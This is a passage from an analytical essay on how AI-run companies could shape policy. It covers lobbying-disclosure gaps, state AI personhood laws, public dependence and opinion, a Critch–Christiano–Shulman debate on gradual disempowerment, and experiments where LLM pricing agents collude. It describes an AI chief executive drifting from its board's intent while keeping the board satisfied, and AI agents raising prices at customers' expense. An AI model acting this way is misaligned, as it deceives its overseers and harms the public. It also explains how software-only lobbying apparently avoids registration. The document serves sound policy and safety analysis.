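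Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in a 2024 case about social media companies. She asked whether a company that leaves content decisions to an AI tool is still making the kind of human choice that the Constitution protects. The Court has not answered her question.

Federal law still restricts what companies can do with their money:

- Corporations can't give money directly to federal candidates. They can set up a political action committee to do so, but its money has to come from voluntary donations, mainly by shareholders, managers and their families. An AI-run company might have very few people to ask.
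- Some LLCs can donate, depending on how they are taxed, but the donation then counts as coming from their members. The rules make no provision for an LLC that has none.
- Foreign citizens without permanent US residence, foreign companies and foreign governments can't spend money on US elections. They also can't take part in a US company's decisions about election spending. Software has no nationality, but a US company could break this rule if it let a foreign firm's model choose candidates and that firm had influenced the choice.

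Every federal political committee must also have a treasurer who signs its reports, and it can't raise or spend money while the post is vacant. A company that buys its own election advertisements must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it didn't coordinate them with a candidate. These rules seem to assume a human signer. An AI-run company could hire a person to sign. That person would be responsible for the report's accuracy but might not know why the company preferred one candidate to another.

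### Would anyone have to report lobbying by software?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires the spending reports that Brulle studied. Whether a company has to register and file these reports depends on three things.

The company must make lobbying contacts. These are spoken or written messages, including emails, on behalf of a client to members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials about a law, rule or other federal policy. Committee testimony, comments on the public record of a proposed rule and material distributed to the general public don't count.

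There must also be a lobbyist. The Act defines this as an individual whom a client pays for work that includes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of the time they work for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Research and preparation for the contacts count towards the 20%.

Finally, registration is required only if enough money is involved. A company with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm is exempt for a client that pays it no more than $3,500 in a quarter. Otherwise the company or firm must register within 45 days, then report each quarter how much money was involved, which issues the lobbying covered, which parts of the government it reached, and who the lobbyists were.

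Software almost certainly can't be a lobbyist under this definition, because "individual" in federal law normally means a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), for example, a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system couldn't be the inventor on a patent, because the patent statute requires inventors to be individuals. A company whose only advocate is software therefore has no lobbyist to whom the 20% test could apply, so it apparently has no duty to register, however many emails it sends Congress.

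AI can also bring human employees below the threshold. Suppose a manager works 520 hours in a quarter and spends 130 of them, or 25%, researching bills and writing to congressional offices. She is a lobbyist. If software does most of the research and writing, and she spends only 26 hours checking and sending its letters, her share falls to 5%. She is then no longer a lobbyist, even if she sends ten times as many letters as before. If nobody else at the company is one either, the company doesn't have to register.

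| How an AI-run company tries to influence federal policy | Would the Act require a report? |
|---|---|
| It hires a firm with human lobbyists | Yes, if it pays the firm more than $3,500 in a quarter |
| It employs a human lobbyist who uses AI | Yes, if it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter, though it doesn't have to list the cost of AI separately |
| Its software writes to Congress and it has no human lobbyist | Apparently not |
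| It comments on a proposed rule | No |
| It pays for a campaign to get voters to write to Congress | Usually not |

Hiring the human lobbyists whom officials are most likely to trust would therefore make the company's lobbying visible. Lobbying reports would name the company as the client, but they would not reveal that software had chosen its position. If the company instead hired another company that had only software, it seems that neither would have to register.

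The Act's penalties also depend on what somebody knew. A person who knowingly fails to comply can face a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one who does so "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years. If software made the decision, knowledge would be at least as hard to prove as it was in the net neutrality case.

Lobbying of state and local governments might attract even less attention. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* suggests that AI could therefore have more influence there than in Washington. States have their own disclosure laws, so a company might have to report the same emails in one state but not in another.

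### The European register

The European Union's transparency register, which the main EU institutions agreed to make stricter in 2021, would be harder for an AI-run company to avoid. It covers any person, company or group that tries to influence EU policy, however little staff time they spend on it. It also covers some activities that the US law mostly leaves out, such as campaigns urging the public to write to officials and contributions to public consultations.

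But not everyone who lobbies has to join the register. An organisation has to join before it can do certain things, such as meet a European commissioner, but it can email officials without joining. The main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register, which wouldn't matter much to a company that doesn't want such meetings.

The form is also designed for lobbying done by people. Organisations must estimate how much they spend on lobbying and how many staff work on it, measured in full-time jobs. A company that lobbied heavily using software could truthfully report almost no staff. But it would also have to name the person legally responsible for the company, so officials would at least have someone to contact.

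### State laws on AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI from becoming a legal person, and four of those states have passed such laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and applies the same rule to animals and the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers describes four state laws, including North Dakota's, as bans, but Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person".

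A Tennessee law that became official in April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Its sponsors were worried about companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs* (2026).

But the law doesn't appear to prevent such appointments. A company that follows instructions from software is still a legal person in Tennessee. AI Frontiers points out that these laws leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. According to Liebman, Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies operated by AI.

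Some other bills would go further. Ohio's would bar AI from holding leadership positions in a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Missouri's *HB 1746* would exclude AI from the definition of a person and declare it non-sentient (Missouri House of Representatives).

None of these bills appears to have become law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. In June the article listed bills as pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, but it also listed Tennessee, where the law had already passed. AI Frontiers counted only four laws on 1 September. Ohio's legislature can pass its bill until the end of December, but the other states' regular sessions had ended by the summer, so supporters there will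 probably have to start again in 2027.

Even Ohio's ban would be easy to get round. A company could appoint a human president who always accepts an AI's advice, so the AI would hold no position. It could also register in another state and still do business in Ohio. A ban on AI decisions about political spending would address lobbying more directly, but regulators would need access to a company's records to enforce it.

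An AI Frontiers article opposes broad bans partly because a court can't fine an AI system that owns nothing. It suggests that AI agents with their own goals and property might obey the law to avoid losing that property. The article admits this is speculative and also warns that AI could use legal rights to accumulate wealth and political power.

### Where to draw the line

John Nay asks how governments should change lobbying disclosure laws, and where to draw the line between human and AI influence on policy. He thinks AI should "stop short" of making law, but he doesn't propose a definition. Congress does not appear to have taken up these questions.

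Some existing laws require people to disclose their use of AI in other situations. California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote in an election, but this doesn't seem to cover a legislator's vote on a bill. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A private letter to an official isn't published, so this rule wouldn't apply to it. The Act also usually requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, which might cover a program that exchanged emails with an official.

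A simple option is to require a label on every lobbying letter that AI helped write. This would be cheap, but the label would soon apply to nearly every letter, so officials would learn very little from it. They would also have no practical way to check whether AI had helped write an unlabeled letter.

A better rule would depend on how much an organisation lobbies, as the EU register partly does. Congress could require any organisation to register if it contacts federal officials about policy more than a set number of times a quarter, whether a person or a program sends the messages. The organisation would report how many messages it sent, who controls it, and whether a person approved its position. The threshold should be high enough that a small charity could write to its representatives without hiring a lawyer. Congress would also have to require a human signer who had seen the company's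 instructions to its software, because otherwise the signer could truthfully deny knowing what they were.

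## Would the people who profit side with the companies?

A company run by AI could lawfully do much of what other companies do to influence rules, but it can't vote, and it may have no employees to vote its way. It would need people to take its side in elections and referendums. The likeliest candidates are those who gain from it, and they gain in quite different ways:

| Group | What it gets from the companies | What a strict rule might cost it |
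|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and pension savers | Dividends and higher share prices | Part of the value of their savings |
| Customers | Cheap or free goods | Higher prices, or the loss of a service |
| People living on severance or dividends | An income without a job | Nothing, if the money has already arrived |
| Governments | Tax revenue | Money for public services, if companies leave |

Whether people side with the companies depends a lot on how they receive the money. Critch and Russell imagine severance packages that are sometimes large enough to retire on. But people who already have the money lose nothing if the government later restrains the company, unless they used it to buy the company's shares. A company that wanted to keep their loyalty would do better to pay them every month.

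### Gifts and dependence

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the production web companies win support through gifts, such as cars and yachts for homeowners, and through dependence, which makes officials reject a shutdown. In the fastest story, some religious leaders call the new economy a miracle, which makes opposition harder to organise.

A family that gets all its food from a company's farms depends on the company in a way that a homeowner given a yacht does not, because the family couldn't manage without the farms. It is in the position of Critch and Russell's acacia ants, which protect their only source of food. The same paper mentions colonies that at first depended on a home country and later became independent enough to revolt. The AI industry is like one of these colonies because it needs people at first, and its companies have a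 reason to please people only as long as they need them.

The ant comparison leaves out people's ability to regulate companies they depend on. Most of us would be in serious trouble within days if the water and electricity companies stopped working, but few of us think they should be free of rules. Governments control their prices and inspect them largely because everyone depends on them. So dependence is a strong argument against suddenly shutting down AI-run companies, but a much weaker one against taxing them, auditing them or requiring them to have human managers.

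A company can get around this by threatening to withdraw if a rule passes, because its customers then have to treat the rule as they would a shutdown.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

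They compare this with rentier states, countries that live on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs its taxpayers less and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing the companies and sharing out the money, could move the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments depend heavily on a government they have little economic power over. They think this could happen without anyone planning it. AI companies already resist some regulation to protect future profits, and governments already compete for AI for its economic and military value.

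The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and analogy, and the evidence from oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied oil-producing countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. But Norway still needed its people's work, so its experience is weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the work.

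Even a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may need their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. That may happen, but the prediction could be wrong even if the claim about taxes is right.

### Employers who recruit their workers

Companies run by people already ask for political help from those who depend on them, starting with their own staff. In surveys that the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez reports in *Politics at Work*, one in four US employees said in 2015 that their bosses had at some time tried to mobilise them politically. Nearly four in ten said so around the 2016 election. Half of managers reported doing it.

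Much of this contact is mild. In the 2015 survey, Hertel-Fernandez found that 11% of workers had received only encouragement to register and vote, while 13% had heard from their employers about particular issues or candidates. The practice seems to be spreading. The American Prospect cites a business group's estimate that the share of employees hearing from their bosses about politics rose from 7% in 2000 to 31% in 2014, though the group helps firms do this and may want it to look popular.

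Managers rated mobilising workers as about as effective as hiring a professional lobbyist, and more effective than donating to campaigns. This is weak evidence of what the messages achieve, because the managers were judging their own methods, but it suggests why companies keep sending them.

Some of the messages inform people about their own interests. One renewable energy company asked its workers to contact Congress about a tax credit for wind power and warned them, probably correctly, that sales would fall if the credit expired. Others come closer to threats. The paper manufacturer Georgia Pacific sent its workers a list of the candidates it supported in 2012 and warned them that they might "suffer the consequences" if those candidates lost.

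Workers were most likely to respond to their employers' political messages if they feared for their jobs, worried about retaliation or had little political privacy at work. In the surveys, 16% of employees said that somebody at their workplace had suffered political retaliation. Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* estimates that between 4 and 14 million Americans have been exposed to coercive messages, but it also reports that most workers who heard from their employers did not feel intimidated.

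A partly automated company would still have staff it could recruit for political activity, though a fully automated one would not. The AI manager of the San Francisco shop described earlier already sets its workers' schedules. US law gives private employers wide freedom to involve their workers in politics, and even lets them make political activity a condition of the job. Hertel-Fernandez's account of the law does not distinguish between instructions sent by a person and those sent by a program.

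### Proposition 22

In California, Uber and Lyft recruited their customers as well. A 2019 state law would have made them treat their drivers as employees, with a minimum wage, overtime and sick pay. The two companies, along with delivery companies such as DoorDash, put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot to exempt themselves, and it won 58% of the vote.

The supporters raised $202.9 million and the opponents $19.7 million, making the campaign the most expensive for a ballot measure in the state's history, according to Ballotpedia. The winning side raised about $20 for each of the ten million votes it received. This looked like a good investment, because the combined market value of Uber and Lyft rose by $10 billion the day after the vote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, Lyft, gig companies win fight against labor unions*.

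Unlike ordinary campaigns, the companies could also reach people through their own apps. A quarter of voters had been undecided earlier in the race, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reports, and the companies sent notifications to drivers and customers as well as saturating television with advertisements. At times, Uber drivers couldn't pick up passengers until they had tapped "Yes On Prop 22" or "OK", according to LAist. Uber and Lyft also threatened to leave California if they lost, PBS reports.

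This is the closest human case to the production web stories, since voters faced the loss of a service they used and heard about it from the company that provided it. But the companies also outspent their opponents ten to one, so nobody can tell how much the app messages or the threat contributed. Many voters may also have believed that drivers should be able to work as contractors.

Uber and Lyft lost an earlier vote in Austin, Texas. In 2016 they spent more than $8 million on a referendum to avoid fingerprint checks for their drivers, but about 56% of voters sided with the city. Both companies stopped operating there within days, and smaller services took over some of their business. The following year the Texas legislature overrode the city's rule, and Uber and Lyft returned.

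Austin's voters kept the rule even though they risked losing a convenient service, so money, customers and a threat to leave aren't always enough to win a vote. But people still had other ways to get home. State legislators then gave the companies what the voters had refused, so losing a referendum may not matter much to a company with allies elsewhere in government.

### Oil dividends and coal jobs

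A taxi app is a minor convenience compared with an income. Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into an investment fund and, since 1982, has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In most recent years the dividend has been between about $1,000 and $2,000. The state has no income tax. Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, wanted residents to have a personal reason to protect the fund from politicians.

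Alaskans have protected the dividend they receive from the state's Permanent Fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and about 83% said no. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger payments.

Alaskans have defended the oil companies far less consistently. In 2007 the state raised oil taxes under Governor Sarah Palin, who was very popular at the time, and in 2008 it gave residents an extra $1,200 each. Voters later sided with the industry twice. They narrowly kept a tax cut for oil companies in 2014, and about 58% rejected a tax increase in 2020. The dividend probably doesn't explain those votes, because it comes from the fund's investments and a change in oil taxes would hardly affect the next payment. Jobs in the industry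 and a campaign that oil companies largely paid for are better explanations.

People who receive a regular payment may defend it, and whoever they think sends it, more than the industry that earned the money. Recipients might well oppose taxing a production web company that sent out the cheques itself, but they might ask for higher taxes if the government taxed the companies and sent out the cheques. Alaska gives some reason to doubt that payments leave citizens powerless, since its governors have had more to fear from dividend recipients than the recipients have had to fear from them. But those recipients could vote the governors out, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which voting counts for less.

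In coal regions, political loyalty to the industry has outlasted most of the jobs. West Virginia had more than 100,000 coal miners in the late 1940s and fewer than 15,000 in 2016. All three of its representatives, two of them Democrats, voted against the 2009 climate bill. The next year Joe Manchin won a Senate seat there after running an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle.

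Ordinary interests explain part of this, because the state got nearly all its electricity from coal and relied on it for tax revenue. But the sociologists Shannon Bell and Richard York argued in 2010 that the industry had also worked to keep coal central to the state's identity as the jobs disappeared, for example through a group called Friends of Coal. For mining families, that identity came from generations of shared work and danger. People who receive free goods from automated factories would have no such shared history, so their loyalty might end soon after the goods stopped coming.

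### AI is widely used and widely disliked

Americans' views of AI have soured as their use of it has increased, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people defend the industry. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), released in March, reports both trends. In an NBC News poll the same month, 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, even though about 56% of Americans said in another survey that they used AI tools (Fortune, 2026).

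Public opinion of AI then worsened. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. By the November elections, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit.

The share of people who view AI negatively depends on how pollsters ask. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and only 11% a positive one, because about half were unsure or didn't answer. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good, with almost nobody undecided. Because of this difference, the two polls don't show that negative views jumped from 39% to 57% in a month, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in both.

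The October poll also asked people about themselves. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that half said AI was good for them personally. Since 57% said it was bad for society, at least 7% must have said both, and the true share could be much larger. This isn't surprising, because research on elections has long found that many people vote according to how they think the country is doing, and not only by their own finances.

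People also seem able to use a technology and still want limits on its makers, much as they do with electricity companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said it would be good to slow down AI development and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, partly because they hope for medical discoveries and want the US to stay ahead of China.

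Local tax revenue hasn't changed many minds either. In polling earlier in 2026, more people expected data centers to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. But large majorities in the November exit polls opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them.

### Why users are not yet dependants

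In a March 2026 poll, only 12% of voters found AI very useful in their daily lives and 29% found it not useful at all, as Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports. A month later, 43% said it made no difference to their personal lives, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. These polls are evidence against the idea that any benefit, however small, is enough to win people's support for the companies. They don't show how people would behave if AI-run companies fed and housed them, because today's benefits are tiny by comparison.

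People who would hardly notice losing a chatbot have little reason to fight for the company behind it, and they can probably switch to a competitor. People become dependent on a company only if it provides a large part of their living and nobody else can quickly replace what it provides. Many Americans can already imagine such dependence. In the October poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

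Even people who depend on a company won't automatically campaign for it, because they have the same collective action problem as the public in the $20 loss example. Somebody has to organise them, and a company that talks to its customers every day can do this cheaply. Uber's notifications, for example, let users take political action by tapping their screens.

A company would have a real chance of turning the people who depend on it into allies if there were many of them, a rule would clearly hurt them, and the company could reach them directly. Today's AI companies can reach people directly, but they mostly lack a large number of dependants.

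### Who owns the shares

Shareholders have a more direct stake, but few families own much stock. According to the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances, about 58% of US families owned shares in 2022, mostly through retirement accounts and funds. The richest 10% of households own close to 90% of the total value, and the poorer half own about 1%.

Among families that owned shares, the median holding was about $52,000. If a lenient rule raised share prices by 2%, a family with that much would gain $1,040, once and on paper. It would lose far more if the same rule led one of its members to lose a job that paid $50,000 a year. Pension savers also rarely vote their own shares, because fund managers do that for them. Savers are therefore unlikely to become a large political force on the companies' side, unless they lose their jobs and come to live on their investments.

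Rich households have a stronger reason to support the companies and more money to do it with. In Fox News's April poll, 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. This gap fits that claim, but richer voters may also have jobs in which AI is more helpful, and the poll had no question about owning shares.

The people and companies that stand to profit from AI disagree about how much the government should restrain it. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman withdrew his planned second donation to Leading the Future amid massive pushback from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, an investor who had given to the group, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't do so again. Anthropic funded the other side.

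Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that owners would be wrong to support unrestrained AI-run companies even for selfish reasons. He starts from what a company keeps to reinvest:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Companies that keep more of their earnings can grow faster. Suppose two companies each earn 10% a year on their capital, and one pays half of its earnings to its owners while the other pays nothing. After 30 years the first has grown to about 4.3 times its original size and the second to about 17.4 times. Pueyo concludes that competition would favour companies with no effective owners, or companies owned only by other companies, and that human owners would end up with nothing, just like workers. He thinks this gives the rich a reason to help restrain the companies, and that a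 few who understood it could persuade others.

But a company that pays no dividends can still make its owners rich. Amazon paid none for decades, yet its founder became one of the richest people in the world during that time because the money the company kept made his shares more valuable. Owners lose only if they can no longer sell their shares, replace the managers or demand the profits. Pueyo's argument therefore depends on owners losing control, which would require weak laws as well as capable software. Even an owner who expected to lose control in 30 years might still prefer to collect the profits until then.

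### Does the alliance need deception?

Suppose a company gives every household goods worth $5,000 a year, and a proposed rule would end the gifts but prevent harm that costs each household $8,000 a year. These made-up figures help distinguish two decisions that are easy to confuse.

If a single household refused the goods, it would lose $5,000 and the harm would continue, so everybody accepts them, including those who want the rule. But voting for the rule costs a household nothing if the rule fails, and leaves the household $3,000 a year better off if the rule passes. Well-informed people would therefore take the goods and vote against the company. Accepting a company's goods doesn't make somebody its ally, which may partly explain why so many people use AI and distrust the industry.

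The gifts would win votes if they were worth more than $8,000, and the company could then rely on voters' ordinary self-interest alone. They would also win votes if people thought the harm cost them less than $5,000. People could think this without being lied to, because the harm may be uncertain or decades away, or may fall mostly on other people. In the production web stories, even the companies' board members can't tell where things are heading, so the public could be badly mistaken too.

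Support for Proposition 22 probably came from both self-interest and confusion. Don Pruitt, an accountant in Stockton who also drove for Lyft, told The Christian Science Monitor that he was relieved it had passed, because he could keep driving. There is no reason to think he was fooled. But the measure's promise of 120% of the minimum wage covered only the time between accepting a ride and finishing it. KQED reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the guarantee at $5.64 an hour after accounting for waiting time and wear on the car, when employees were due to get at least $13. Uber and Lyft disputed this and commissioned their own study. A voter who saw only the 120% could easily have believed that drivers were getting a raise.

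The company in the example could also take the gifts away from individual households that oppose it. A secret ballot makes this difficult because it hides how each person voted, but the company can still see who signs a petition, files a comment under their own name, donates to a campaign or taps a button in its app. People who depended on such a company might stay silent in public and still vote against it, so officials who judged opinion by letters and comments would overestimate its support.

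## Could human interests answer with AI advocates of their own?

People who depend on a company may be afraid to oppose it in public, but software could argue for them. Some commenters on Critch's post doubt that people would need such help. They argue that if AI systems do what their owners want, companies run by AI will have no reason to harm people.

### Would obedient AI be enough?

AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what the people it works for intend. Paul Christiano asks why aligned companies would end up maximising production. Shareholders want profits they can spend, but they also need to eat and breathe. If all of a company's software is aligned with them, it shouldn't use up their drinking water. An AI chief executive that noticed that production was endangering them could explain this to the board and ask for help.

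Critch replies that competition favours companies that put growth ahead of everything else. Christiano thinks that protecting people costs too little for this to matter. In his example, an investor saves 95% of her income when the average is 99%, and her share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Even this seems too pessimistic, because if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, her wealth grows 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, and her share falls by only 31%.

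Pueyo's calculation looked much worse for owners because one of his companies paid out half its earnings. If that company paid out 5% instead, it would grow to 15.2 times its original size in 30 years, while the company that paid out nothing would grow to 17.4 times.

Christiano is probably right about anything that companies can pay for, such as food and clean water. But some protections slow companies down. If a law requires a person to approve every major deal, and approval takes a week, a company that obeys it may lose most of its deals to companies elsewhere that don't have to wait. Four per cent of income is a poor estimate of that loss.

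Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argues that powerful governments would have the means and the motive to regulate an AI race. When he wrote in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an unregulated race could kill everyone, including the leaders. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and Shulman expects them to be as motivated as they have been to avoid nuclear war. He acknowledges that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

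### Critch's answers

Critch objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Even if each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is practically zero. But companies survive many bad decisions, and the errors would be much more dangerous if they all pushed in the same direction.

He describes how that could happen. At first, an AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may even warn the board that its decisions will get worse. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the meetings, but they can't reach an agreement.

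Christiano considers an AI system like this misaligned, because it keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants, so part of the dispute is about what "misaligned" means. A more useful question, suggested by another commenter, is how much work it takes to check that a system still follows its owners' intent. If a small team can check this in a couple of days, competition is the main obstacle, and a law could require the checks. If checking takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, the main problem is technical.

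Critch answered Shulman by describing how changes could add up when each is too small for leaders to notice and regulate. In the example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a business subculture in one of them starts to put efficiency first. The shift is too subtle to make the leaders of the two societies meet and regulate it. The subculture's companies make their society more productive, and by the time that society threatens its rival, its leaders have little power left to restrain the companies. The rival then lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. Critch's personal estimate was at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind would end in human extinction this century.

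Christiano asks why the efficient subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also save and invest. Critch says the easiest way for these people to gain influence will often be to invest in the efficient companies or copy them. Christiano points out that this doesn't explain what gave those companies their initial advantage.

Critch's answer seems stronger as an account of regulatory capture than of extinction. The leaders in Shulman's argument act because their own lives are in danger, but a rule that lets companies skip one more human check doesn't endanger anybody's life that year. Industries often win narrow, technical changes like this. A legislature could guard against them by comparing the share of major decisions that people approve with its level on a fixed date. If the share fell by two percentage points a year, no single year's drop would look alarming,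 but a law could require a public review once the share was ten points below its starting level.

Christiano and Shulman's argument depends on AI systems that follow their owners' intent for years at a time and tell them unwelcome truths. Critch's argument depends on systems that are good enough for companies to buy but not reliable enough for owners to stop checking them. Many possible systems fit that description, and companies tend to buy software once it is profitable, which may be long before it is reliable. But Christiano is still right that better alignment would remove much of the danger.

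Even perfect obedience would protect only the people the AI obeys. Tobacco companies served their shareholders by prolonging doubts about whether smoking causes disease. An aligned AI lobbyist for a tobacco company would presumably do the same, and do so effectively. If Christiano is right, AI-run companies would be unlikely to wipe out their owners along with everybody else, but they could still out-lobby people who own few shares.

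### Would the companies lobby as one bloc?

AI-run companies would be a greater threat if they acted together, because even a company that outperforms every other lobbyist is only one lobbyist. Critch expects the parts of different societies that maximise production to cooperate very well. Christiano tests this with the example of widgets, where Critch would be right only if the US and Chinese widget industries cooperated better than the US and China do. But an American company that gave its manufacturing secrets to Chinese rivals would lose business, and one that sold them for a good price would be doing what benefits the US anyway. Critch answers that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but that would be an ordinary bargain.

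Christiano's argument is convincing about trade secrets but less so about politics. The two widget industries could lobby their governments for the same thing without cooperating. As rivals, each could push for looser safety rules by arguing that the other country's rules are looser.

The AI industry didn't seem to act as a bloc in 2026. Anthropic provided half of one super PAC network's funds, and OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the rival network. The people who made those choices may have acted partly on their beliefs about AI, as well as their companies' interests. Software told only to maximise profit might not split in the same way, although companies whose profits depend on different rules would still oppose each other.

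The best evidence on whether AI systems cooperate at other people's expense comes from pricing experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two programs using OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The programs' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Each program could see both firms' past prices, but they couldn't exchange messages.

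Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other repeated that profit was the main goal, and led to profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers also reset the simulations and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into a program's notes. The program then charged substantially more, so concern about price wars seems to be part of the explanation. A later check with the newer GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

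The incentives are easy to calculate from the demand formula in the paper. In this market the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Each firm earns about $22 a round if both charge the first price, and $34 if both charge the second. A firm that cuts its price to about $1.65 while its rival stays at $1.93 earns $41, but only until the rival responds. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, keeping the high price is the better choice when

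34 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 41 + 22*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Here *δ* is the value a firm puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. The condition holds if *δ* is above about 0.4, so even a fairly impatient firm has reason not to undercut its rival.

This kind of cooperation breaks down easily when the firms are less alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1:

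| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AI programs | 22% |
| One patient program and one that maximises immediate profit | 10% |
| One program with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |
| Three patient programs | 36% |
| Four patient programs | 11% |
| Five patient programs | 3% |

Pairing a language model with an older kind of pricing algorithm also kept prices near the competitive level.

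Newer models may collude too, though the evidence is limited. In a pilot reported in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), programs based on GPT-6-Luna colluded in three of five markets. After a new copy replaced one of the two programs, prices stayed in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds. But the new copies started by charging more than a monopolist would, so customers were no better off.

Lobbying together would be harder than keeping prices high was in these experiments. Each program receives its rival's price every round and can respond at once, whereas a company may take months to discover that a partner didn't do its share of a lobbying campaign. A production web would also have far more than five companies. On this evidence, silent cooperation among them would probably fail.

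But companies can openly agree to lobby together. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally lets them campaign together for laws they want. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railways had jointly campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. AI-run companies could sign a contract to share the cost of a campaign and check each other's spending. They could also divide a legislature's committees between their lobbyists, much as AI programs that sold several products divided the market between them in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

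Whether the companies form a bloc therefore depends mainly on whether they want the same things, rather than on their ability to cooperate. People who oppose one company could sometimes find allies among its competitors, but this would be least likely for rules that affect all the companies alike, such as a requirement for human managers.

### AI for citizens and small groups

People can also use AI to follow what agencies are doing. Suppose an analyst at a small charity needs 40 hours to read a proposed rule, find the parts that matter and write a comment. In a working year of 1,600 hours, she can respond to 40 rules. If AI wrote the first draft and she spent eight hours checking it, she could respond to 200.

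Industry can use the same software, and in the earlier contest model, cheaper advocacy for both sides leaves the odds unchanged. But the model assumes that both sides already take part, and Wagner worries mainly that public groups drop out. The charity's 160 extra comments would help most where no one else had opposed the industry. They might still not be enough, because a company can threaten to sue over a rule, and lawsuits are expensive even with AI.

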